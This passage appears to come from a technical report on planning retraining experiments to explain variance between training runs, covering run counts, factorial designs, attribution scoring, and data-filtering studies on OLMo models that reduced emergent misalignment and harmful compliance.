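With three to five runs per dataset, only very large differences in variance are detectable. For three runs, the two F percentiles are 39 and 4, so R has to be at least 156, which means the larger standard deviation is at least 12.5 times the smaller. With five runs, it still has to be at least 4.9 times the smaller. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes a comparison of two training methods with two runs each, in which one sample variance was about 9.5 times the other and the F-test gave a p-value of about 0.4.

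Earlier work on seeds mostly concerned averages. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) applied power analysis to reinforcement learning and gave an example in which a difference between two algorithms went undetected with five seeds but was detected with ten. The number of runs needed to detect a shift in an average depends on the size of the shift relative to the spread, so the developer has to estimate the spread first. The number needed to detect a variance ratio R depends only on R. A more stable training procedure therefore reduces the runs needed to detect a given shift in the mean, but not those needed to detect a given variance ratio.

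### What a factorial design saves

To study code and refusal examples separately, a developer could do 67 training runs on the full data, 67 without code and 67 without refusals, or 201 in all. If either subset doubled the variance, the developer would probably detect the effect. The developer could not detect an interaction between the subsets, because no run leaves out both.

A factorial design adds runs on the dataset without either subset, so every run contributes to the estimates for both. With n runs in each of the four cells, the estimated effect of a subset on the log variance has a variance of 2/(n − 1) instead of 4/(n − 1). Detecting a doubling takes 34 runs per cell, or 136 in total (140 by the exact calculation). The same runs can be used to test the interaction, whose coefficient in the log-variance model has the same standard error as the subsets' coefficients. In the earlier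 example all three coefficients are 0.35, so 136 runs would give each about an 80% chance of being significant.

But the factorial design estimates only the average effect. In that example, removing either subset from the full data divides the variance by four, and three groups of 18 runs (54 in total) would be enough to detect both effects. The factorial design needs fewer runs when a subset has a similar effect whether or not the other is present.

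Many small cells are also less efficient for estimating any single effect, because estimating each cell's mean uses one degree of freedom. In simulations by Li and colleagues with eight cells, a factor that multiplied the variance by about four was significant 34% of the time with three runs per cell and 81% with six. Six runs per cell is 48 runs in total, compared with 38 for a direct comparison of two datasets, but the 48 runs provide estimates of seven effects.

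### Why interactions can take 4 or 16 times as many runs

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) considers a treatment that raises an outcome by 25 in one group and 15 in another. The main effect is the average, 20, and the interaction is the difference, 10. The estimated difference has twice the standard error of the estimated average. Because the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is one quarter as large relative to its standard error, so detecting it with equal power requires 4² = 16 times the sample.

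*Interaction analyses* (2019) gives a factor of only 4 for an interaction half the size of the main effect, and 16 for one a quarter of the size. Those factors apply when the two estimates have equal standard errors, as the coefficients in the log-variance model do. The two rules use different definitions of "half the size". Suppose code doubles the variance on average:

| Definition of an interaction half the size | Code multiplies the variance by | Total runs in four cells |
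|---|---|---|
| Half the main effect's coefficient | 2.83 with refusals, 1.41 without | About 530 |
| Difference between the two effects is half the average effect | 2.38 with refusals, 1.68 without | About 2,100 |

The number of runs needed also depends on how the main effect is defined. If it means the effect of removing code from the full dataset, its standard error is larger, and an interaction half that size needs 8 times the runs. Stating the two separate effects, such as 2.38 and 1.68, avoids the ambiguity. Sengupta, for instance, reports an interaction of 0.012 between two changes to a model and explains that turning one on changes the other's benefit by 0.024.

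Sengupta could detect interactions of that size with two seeds per configuration because the seed changed the loss so little. The largest interaction was about nine times its standard error. Low seed variance doesn't make interactions between variance effects easier to detect, because the precision of an estimated log variance depends on the number of runs, not on the size of the variance.

An experiment with 80% power for a main effect has only 10% power for an interaction that would need 16 times the sample to reach 80%. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* calculates that statistically significant estimates of such an interaction average more than three times the true value.

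### Heavy tails

If the readout has a kurtosis of κ instead of 3, the value for a normal distribution, the developer has to multiply the number of runs by about (κ − 1)/2.

Knopov and Shvai analyzed a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, but the worst model was 8 points below the median. The kurtosis was 8.4, which multiplies the number of runs needed by 3.7, so detecting a doubled variance would take about 240 runs per dataset instead of 67. They found no marked excess of extreme scores among 25 BERT models with different pretraining seeds, each fine-tuned on three language tasks, but a tail like that of the image classifiers could easily go unnoticed in 25 runs.

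A small pilot experiment can't reliably estimate kurtosis. The ordinary sample kurtosis of ten values never exceeds 8.1, so ten runs could not show a kurtosis as high as that of those classifiers. Planning for a kurtosis above 3 is safer unless a larger set of comparable runs suggests otherwise.

### Two clusters and rare failures

When runs form two clusters, the number of runs needed depends on how much the share in each cluster changes. Detecting a drop in the lower cluster's share from 50% to 10% takes about 20 runs per dataset, while detecting a drop from 50% to 25% takes about 58. The 80 seeds per mixture that Zhao and colleagues trained would be enough to estimate a share near 50% to within about 11 percentage points.

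Studying rare failures takes many more runs. If 5% of runs fail, the chance that n runs include no failure is 0.95ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 59 runs. A 1% failure rate requires 299. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, and twenty with up to 14%.

Measuring a change in the failure rate also takes more runs than seeing a failure. Showing that removing a subset halves the rate from 10% to 5% takes about 435 runs per dataset. Comparing variances instead can take about as many. In the earlier example where one run in 20 scores 40 points below the others, the kurtosis is about 15, which would raise the number of runs needed to detect a doubled variance from 67 to roughly 460.

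Knopov and Shvai warn that unseen failures can also make two training methods look equivalent when their true averages differ.

### Evaluation noise

Evaluation noise also raises the number of runs needed, because it moves the ratio of the two variances towards 1. Suppose removing a subset halves the variance due to training, from 2 to 1, and evaluation noise adds 1 to both. The measured variances are then 3 and 2, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, and the number of runs needed per dataset rises from 67 to 192. Subtracting the noise variance afterwards corrects the estimated ratio but does not restore the lost precision.

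Testing each model on more prompts usually takes much less compute than training more models. Ginjala and colleagues expanded one of their test sets from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, which made the evaluation interval nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Almost all the spread evidently came from training, so an even larger test set would have helped little.

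Planning with the binomial formula can lead to more runs than necessary when every run answers the same prompts. On a sentiment test where all 25 BERT models classified 82% of the items correctly, Knopov and Shvai found that the binomial variance was 3.6 times the variance observed between runs. Adding the binomial variance to the observed variance would have raised the planned size of an equivalence test from 5 runs per method to 20.

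### Testing many subsets and pairs

Ten subsets form 45 pairs, so a developer who also tests for pairwise interactions is testing 55 possible effects. If the tests are independent, each uses the 5% level, and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 94%, compared with 40% when testing only the ten subsets.

Keeping that chance at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each test and therefore more runs:

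| Number of tests | Critical value | Runs per dataset to detect a doubled variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 67 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 112 |
| 55 | 3.31 | 145 |

The last row applies only to effects measured by comparing two datasets. An interaction between two removals involves four datasets, and its estimate is less precise.

Correcting for multiple tests adds fewer runs than increasing the number of datasets does, because the critical value rises slowly with the number of tests. Removing each of ten subsets separately takes 11 groups of 67 runs, or 737 in total, before any correction. Every comparison uses the full-data group, so making that group about three times as large as the others reduces the uncorrected total to about 580. With equal groups and the correction for ten tests, the total is 1,232. These experiments remove one subset at a time, so they would not test any pairs of subsets.

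### A staged budget for ten subsets

A developer can avoid most of these runs by using the early ones to choose which subsets to investigate further. The table is based on the assumption that the early stages narrow ten subsets down to three.

| Stage | R = 4 | R = 2 | R = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the full data | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Shortlist three subsets using gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Train on all eight combinations of the three | 48 | 144 | 392 |
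| Confirm one finding with fresh runs | 36 | 134 | 384 |
| Total | 104 | 298 | 796 |
| For comparison: remove each of the ten separately | 198 | 737 | 2,112 |

The initial 20 runs show whether there is a spread worth explaining and how much of it is evaluation noise, and they give a first indication of clusters or outliers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends measuring the spread before comparing datasets or recipes, and notes that its control took only one additional run. If the spread is small enough to tolerate, the investigation can end after these 20 runs.

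A pilot this size is also safer for planning comparisons of averages. When Knopov and Shvai used five runs per method to plan equivalence tests on their image classifiers, two-thirds of the pilots led to experiments that were too small. The tests succeeded 60–66% of the time instead of the intended 80%. Planning with an upper confidence limit for the pilot variance raised the success rate to 78–80% but required about 50% more runs. With a 20-run pilot, the equivalent precaution is to multiply the estimated variance by about 1.4.

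Gradient estimates can then rank the subsets without further training, though they remain unproven for variance effects in large language models. Alternatively, one can divide the ten subsets into three groups of similar content and train 20 runs without each group, which adds 60 runs. If removing one group halves the variance and removing either of the others has no effect, the runs without that group will show the lowest variance about 88% of the time. The ranking doesn't need to be statistically significant because it only determines what to test next. If the chosen group has four subsets, a full factorial for R = 2 takes 160 runs instead of 144.

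The factorial experiment on the shortlisted subsets measures their separate effects and their interactions, while the other seven subsets stay in every dataset. For the final stage, the developer picks one finding and trains two new groups of runs, one without that subset and one without an equal amount of random data. The new runs are needed because the finding was the most striking of several, so its original estimate is probably too high. This stage needs no correction for multiple tests because it makes only one comparison, which is fixed in advance.

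For the same reason, the confirmation should be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the factorial suggested. If the factorial indicates a ratio of 2 but the true ratio is 1.5, a confirmation with 67 runs per dataset has only about a 38% chance of detecting the effect. *Interaction analyses* similarly advises against planning a study around an effect size from a small sample.

Whether 298 runs are feasible depends on the model. They would take about 11 minutes on eight graphics processors for image classifiers as quick to train as those of Ilyas and colleagues. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used three runs to compare seeds for its 35-billion-parameter model. Screening on a smaller model takes less compute but may give the wrong answer, since Zhao and colleagues' smaller and larger models formed clusters with different data mixtures. With about 40 runs of the actual model,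 a developer can still test one subset chosen in advance, provided the effect of interest at least doubles or halves the standard deviation.

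## Testing an attribution by retraining

Researchers test an attribution method by retraining models without part of the data and comparing the results with the method's predictions. Some retrain many times, leaving out a different random part each time, and check whether the method ranks the results correctly. Others remove only the examples that the method ranks highest and check whether a behavior disappears. Nearly all published tests of both kinds measure averages, so a developer who wants to explain variance between runs has to adapt them.

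### The linear datamodeling score

The standard measure of ranking accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To calculate it for one readout, a researcher does the following:

1. Draw M random parts of the training data, all the same size (typically half of the data).
2. Train R models with different seeds on each part, and average their readouts.
3. Predict each average by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that part.
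4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the averages. It compares only the two rankings, and is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

*FrED* (2026) defines the prediction in step 3 as this sum. If the scores describe the effect of removing an example, the sum needs a minus sign, as in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026). That paper tests its method on 100 random halves of a collection of Wikipedia text.

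Researchers usually repeat the calculation for many test examples and average the results. Vary and colleagues used 2,000 images for one model and 481 documents for another. A safety readout such as the share of harmful requests answered is a single number, so its LDS is a single correlation. Even if the predictions were worthless, that correlation would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(M − 1) for M parts, or 0.23 for 20 parts and 0.10 for 100. As with datamodels, the developer would also have to build the parts from whole subsets.

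Step 2 averages over seeds, which discards the differences between runs. A method can therefore get a perfect LDS without predicting anything about run-to-run variance.

### Scoring predicted variances

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a distributional LDS for features of the readouts other than the mean. In the variance version, the researcher calculates the variance of the readouts between seeds on each part, instead of their average. The predicted variance is the variance of the shifted readouts from the full-data runs, as in the earlier five-run example. Summing one score per example would not predict it reliably, because the examples' effects on variance can interact even when their shifts are additive.

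Here is an invented example with five parts:

| Part | Predicted average | Actual average | Predicted variance | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 20 | 9 |
| B | 14 | 15 | 12 | 30 |
| C | 17 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| D | 21 | 19 | 9 | 12 |
| E | 26 | 28 | 25 | 25 |

The predicted averages put only C and D in the wrong order, which gives an LDS of 0.9, but the predicted variances have a rank correlation of exactly zero with the actual ones. Reporting only the usual LDS, which is computed from the averages, would hide this failure.

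Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend a third version for benchmarks, based on the Wasserstein distance, because it responds to any change in the distribution. It showed a difference between two ways of approximating the Hessian that did not show up in the ordinary LDS. But it is a poor test of variance predictions, since a shift in the mean can dominate it. For normal distributions, the squared distance is the squared change in the mean plus the squared change in the standard deviation. If removing a subset moves the mean by 3 points and the standard deviation from 5 to 4, the squared distance is 10, and 9 of that comes from the mean. In their retraining experiments, the top tenths of the mean and Wasserstein rankings overlapped by 47% for the concrete data and 54% for the handwritten digits, compared with 8% and 11% for the mean and variance rankings.

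### How seed noise lowers the score

Vary and colleagues separate three sources of error in a measured LDS: the randomness of training, the randomness of the attribution method and the limited number of parts.

Training randomness makes a good method look worse than it is. Let ρ be the correlation between the predictions and the true averages, meaning the averages over unlimited seeds. Let λ be the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance between seeds on the same part divided by the variance of the true averages between parts. With R seeds per part, the measured correlation approaches

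ρ/√(1 + λ/R)

as the number of parts grows. Seed noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the readouts unchanged. But it inflates the variance of the readouts, which is in the denominator of a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904.

Suppose a method has a true correlation of 0.5 in each of the three settings that Vary and colleagues measured:

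| Setting | λ | Measured with 1 seed | With 5 seeds | With 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With five seeds, a common choice, the method would seem clearly worse on images than on text, although it predicts equally well on both. Training on more parts would not help, because the score would only converge to 0.39. Using more seeds would help, but the same number of runs would then cover fewer parts. Vary and colleagues prove that with the best split between seeds and parts, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of runs, so halving the bound takes eight times as many runs.

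They avoid the compromise by estimating the noise and subtracting it, as the earlier example with redrawn datasets did to separate the seed's contribution from the draw's. Using the corrected variance in the correlation removes the attenuation. The error then shrinks as N^(−1/2) with as few as two seeds per part, so halving it takes only four times the runs. This correction accounts for the two- to fivefold reduction in runs mentioned earlier. The formulas are for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, and Vary and colleagues convert the result to a rank correlation by assuming normal distributions. The two correlations differed by about 0.02 at most in the 220 cases they checked.

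The attribution method adds its own noise, because its scores depend on which trained model they are computed from. Researchers often average the scores over several models, and Vary and colleagues can forecast the gain from averaging over many models after trying as few as two. Averaging is suitable only for mean effects, because it removes the differences between runs that a variance effect depends on.

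Using a limited number of parts also biases the rank correlation towards zero. For normally distributed data with a Pearson correlation of 0.5, the rank correlation is 0.48, but the measured value averages 0.39 with four parts. A known formula removes this bias. On the image classifier, the corrected score was as accurate with 32 parts as the uncorrected one with 96. The correction could help this much because averaging over 2,000 images had already removed most of the chance error. For a single safety readout, chance error would matter far more than this bias.

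Vary and colleagues subtract the seed variance, which is the quantity of interest here. Attenuation is much more severe when the same runs are used to test predictions of that variance. Suppose the true variance typically differs between parts by about 20%, which is a standard deviation of 0.2 in its natural logarithm. For normally distributed readouts, even perfect predictions would then have a measured correlation of only about 0.09 with two seeds per part and 0.24 with five. With the 50 seeds that Mlodozeniec and colleagues used, the correlation would be 0.70. A low correlation for variance is weak evidence against a method unless the developer has worked out how high the correlation would be for a perfect method.

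### Removing a single example

Many early tests removed one example at a time, retrained the model, and compared the change with the example's influence score. Influence functions often did badly on these tests. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) cites an earlier paper's conclusion that the estimates for neural networks were "fragile" and "erroneous". It explains the failures by arguing that influence functions predict the response of a model that stays close to the one already trained, rather than the result of retraining.

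Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another explanation, that the effect of one example is tiny compared with the differences between seeds. Suppose the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. Then λ in the attenuation formula is 100, and a perfect method would have a measured correlation of 0.10 with one seed per example, 0.71 with 100 seeds and 0.89 with 400.

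Their experiment with the concrete data followed this pattern. The correlation was close to zero when they compared individual runs, but it approached 90% when they averaged over hundreds of seeds for each removed example. The retrained models did not share seeds with the original ones, so the high correlation did not depend on pairing seeds. The experiment shows that unrolled differentiation can predict single-example effects in a small network, but it does not rule out the 2022 explanation for influence functions in larger models.

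According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the number of models that must be averaged to measure one example's effect grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so halving the error takes four times as many. The 2,550 GPT-2 runs in *LoRIF* tested only 50 examples. These were picked at random before any influence scores were calculated, and their effects on each of 487 test passages were then ranked. Random selection matters because a test of top-ranked examples alone can't reveal important examples that the method missed.

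Single examples are even less suitable for testing variance effects. Removing one from a large dataset will rarely change the variance by as much as the standard error of the variance estimate, even with 50 runs, so whole subsets are the realistic unit to remove.

### Filtering a fine-tuning dataset for OLMo 3

A developer usually cares more about whether deleting the data a method ranks highest will change the model than about the method's overall score. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tested this on OLMo 3, an open language model with public training data. They took the seven-billion-parameter model from just before instruction fine-tuning and trained it with LoRA on 25,000 examples, about 1% of the original fine-tuning data. They then chose seven behaviors on which the fine-tuned and original models differed, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue,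 giving politically liberal answers, telling users that their feelings are valid and refusing harmful requests.

They ranked the examples for each behavior in several ways, using EK-FAC (the approximate influence function), a judge model that read every example, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations), and a method that compares activations before and after fine-tuning. For each ranking, they removed the top 10% of examples, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. They repeated this in a second round with the top 25%.

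Targeted removal rarely worked better than random removal, except for refusal. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with words such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. Deleting the bold markers from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. When Rosser and Lee removed increasing amounts of data in the judge's order, the model presented both sides less often, but the decline was just as fast when they removed data at random.

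Training on only coding problems or only reasoning problems reproduced many of the behaviors. Bold text and validating feelings were less prominent in these models, and refusals did not increase. When Rosser and Lee trained on the coding problems plus the quarter of the data ranked highest for refusal, the increase in refusals returned.

They suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviors through faint signals spread over nearly all the data, so that no small part is responsible. Or the model may have learned the behaviors earlier, as parts of an assistant persona, and almost any fine-tuning data that makes it act as an assistant brings them out together. They favor the second explanation for OLMo 3, because its earlier training already included assistant-style data. Starting the original model's reasoning with the word "Okay" moved most behaviors, but not refusal, towards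 their fine-tuned levels. When they began from a checkpoint without that earlier stage, filtering worked somewhat better, as expected if the persona explanation is right. Redundancy between examples could also explain part of the failure.

The ranking methods were of some use. Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method selected 6,000 examples to remove.

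| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 100% | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly succeeded. With at most 800 answers per model, the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is within evaluation noise. The gap between EK-FAC and the activation comparison exceeds that noise, although EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky examples. That gap could still come from the seed, since *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that emergent misalignment was inconsistent across seeds in most of the open models it tested. The task was also easier than the main one, because the cause was a distinct source that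 made up half of the data.

A single retraining run can be misleading. In the main experiment, removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks (references to theories such as utilitarianism) seemed to work unusually well. But the resulting model also scored like the original model on all the other behaviors, so fine-tuning had apparently failed to turn it into an assistant. Rosser and Lee report no repeat runs with other seeds, which could have shown whether the removal or bad luck caused the failure.

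### A harmful behavior that removal did reduce

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) had more success with OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family. They studied direct preference optimization, a training stage that makes the model favor the accepted answer over the rejected one in pairs of answers to the same prompt. Before this stage, the seven-billion-parameter model refused nearly all harmful requests in their test. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

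To find the cause, the researchers generated 150 prompts that triggered the behavior and calculated how the model's activations differed between a harmful answer and a refusal. They averaged these differences into a single direction and ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched it. Goodfire's web version of the study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, describes the five highest-ranked pairs. In each, the accepted answer complied with an objectionable request and the rejected answer refused, so the labels appear to be reversed.

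Xiao and Aranguri removed the top-ranked pairs, repeated the training and tested each model on 120 prompts from real users. They compared their probe with a toxicity judge and with LESS, the gradient method.

| Ranking method | Harmful answers, 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
| Probe | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
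| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen with the probe, or 8% of the data, reduced harmful answers by 63% from the baseline. The confidence intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts, not the seed, but the random removals give a rough idea of how much runs differ. The harmful answer rates of the baseline and the three random removals have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about three times what the intervals imply. Some of that variation may come from which pairs the random removals deleted. All nine targeted removals had lower rates than all four of these runs, so the overall reduction is unlikely to be due to chance.

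The comparison between ranking methods is less certain. The probe beats the judge by only about 0.75 points at 30,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient rankings become unreliable further down the list, which would explain why LESS did worse with 30,000 pairs than with 12,000. That explanation relies on a single reported rate at each size.

They also tried swapping the accepted and rejected answers instead of removing the pairs. Swapping the probe's top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate to 1.66%, a 78% reduction. Swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%. The rate after the targeted swap was 67% lower than in that control.

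In another test, which resembles removing a whole data source, Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair involving four of the twenty language models that had written the answers. They chose the four most common near the top of the ranking. The best version of this test cut harmful answers by 85%, to 1.17%. Those four models wrote the accepted answer in about 92,600 pairs, so the removal deleted at least 24% of the data. Xiao and Aranguri report no random removal of that size, so it is unknown how much of the reduction came from training on less data.

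These results are more consistent with Rosser and Lee's than the headline figures suggest. Xiao and Aranguri removed a failure to refuse, and refusal was also the behavior that filtering could change in OLMo 3. In both cases the starting model lacked the behavior, and an identifiable group of examples taught it. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different kinds of training.

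### What tests of averages imply for variance

None of these experiments measured how removing a subset changed the variance between seeds. A subset can affect the variance without affecting the average, so an unchanged average after removal doesn't rule out an effect on the variance. A change in the average doesn't establish one either. In the emergent misalignment experiment, removing the risky examples reduced the rate to zero, where the readout can hardly vary, so the variance may well have fallen too, but only because the average did.

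The OLMo 3 results suggest one way a search for responsible subsets could fail. If fine-tuning mainly shifts a model into an assistant persona, runs may differ in how completely they make that shift. Several readouts would then rise and fall together across seeds, and removing any one subset would change the variance no more than removing random data. The failed run in the ethical frameworks test looks like an extreme case of this. This is a conjecture, but a developer can check part of it by testing whether unrelated behaviors are correlated across existing replicates.

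### Confirming a variance effect

A ranking of subsets is a set of hypotheses, and the runs that produced it can't also confirm it. Before training any new models, the developer should fix the ranking and write down which subset to test, whether its removal should raise or lower the variance, the scale of the readout and the rule for failed runs. The rest of the procedure is:

1. Train a group of models without the chosen subset, using seeds that played no part in the ranking.
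2. Train another group of the same size without an equal amount of random data, again with new seeds.
3. Test both groups on prompts that did not help to produce the ranking.
4. Estimate the ratio of the two variances, with a confidence interval.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* follows a similar plan to test effects on averages. It ranks GPT-2's training examples once and reuses that ranking to remove from 50 to 300 of them, so the results of one removal can't affect the choice of examples for the next. Its control removes a different random set of examples for each seed. This is reasonable for an average, but the control runs for a variance effect all have to omit the same set. Step 3 can follow Xiao and Aranguri, who built their probe from generated prompts and tested it on prompts from real users.

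The developer should expect the effect to shrink in the new runs, because chance errors probably helped the top subset to reach the top. If the true effects of the subsets are roughly normally distributed, the best guess for any one of them is

1/(1 + λ/R)

of the distance between its estimate and the average estimate. Here λ/R is again the noise in each estimate divided by the variance of the true effects. With the image classifier's λ of 3.43 and five seeds, the factor is 0.59, so an average readout 5 points above the typical one is more likely to be about 3 points above it. With BERT's λ of 0.19, the factor is 0.96 and selection hardly matters.

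Variance effects shrink much more, because sample variances are noisy. Suppose a developer removes each of ten subsets in turn, with ten runs per dataset, and the true effects on the natural log of the variance have a standard deviation of 0.35. A typical removal then changes the variance by 30 to 40%. The noise in each estimate has a variance of about 0.25, so the shrinkage factor is only 0.33. The subset with the largest apparent reduction will typically seem to cut the variance by about 60% relative to the average removal, but its true reduction will be closer to 27%. A confirmation designed to detect the apparent effect would use about 37 runs per dataset, but detecting the likely true effect would take more than 300.

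Even if none of the ten removals had any effect, the lowest of the ten sample variances would usually be less than half the median. To check whether the subsets differ at all, the developer can calculate the variance of the ten log variances and subtract the 0.25 expected from noise. If nothing is left, the ranking contains no detectable information about variance. Any remainder estimates how much the true values differ, which the shrinkage formula needs. The formula assumes that no subset has a far larger effect than the others, so if a single subset causes most of the spread, the formula will shrink the estimate of that subset's effect too far.

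If a subset passes the test, the developer can also run the test in reverse. Rosser and Lee added the suspected examples to a dataset that did not produce refusals and saw the refusals return. For a variance effect, the developer would add the subset to data on which the runs agree and check whether they start to diverge. A control group of runs would again get the same amount of random data instead. If the spread returns only with the subset, the subset can widen it in more than one mixture. A negative result could also mean that the subset needs other data to have its effect.
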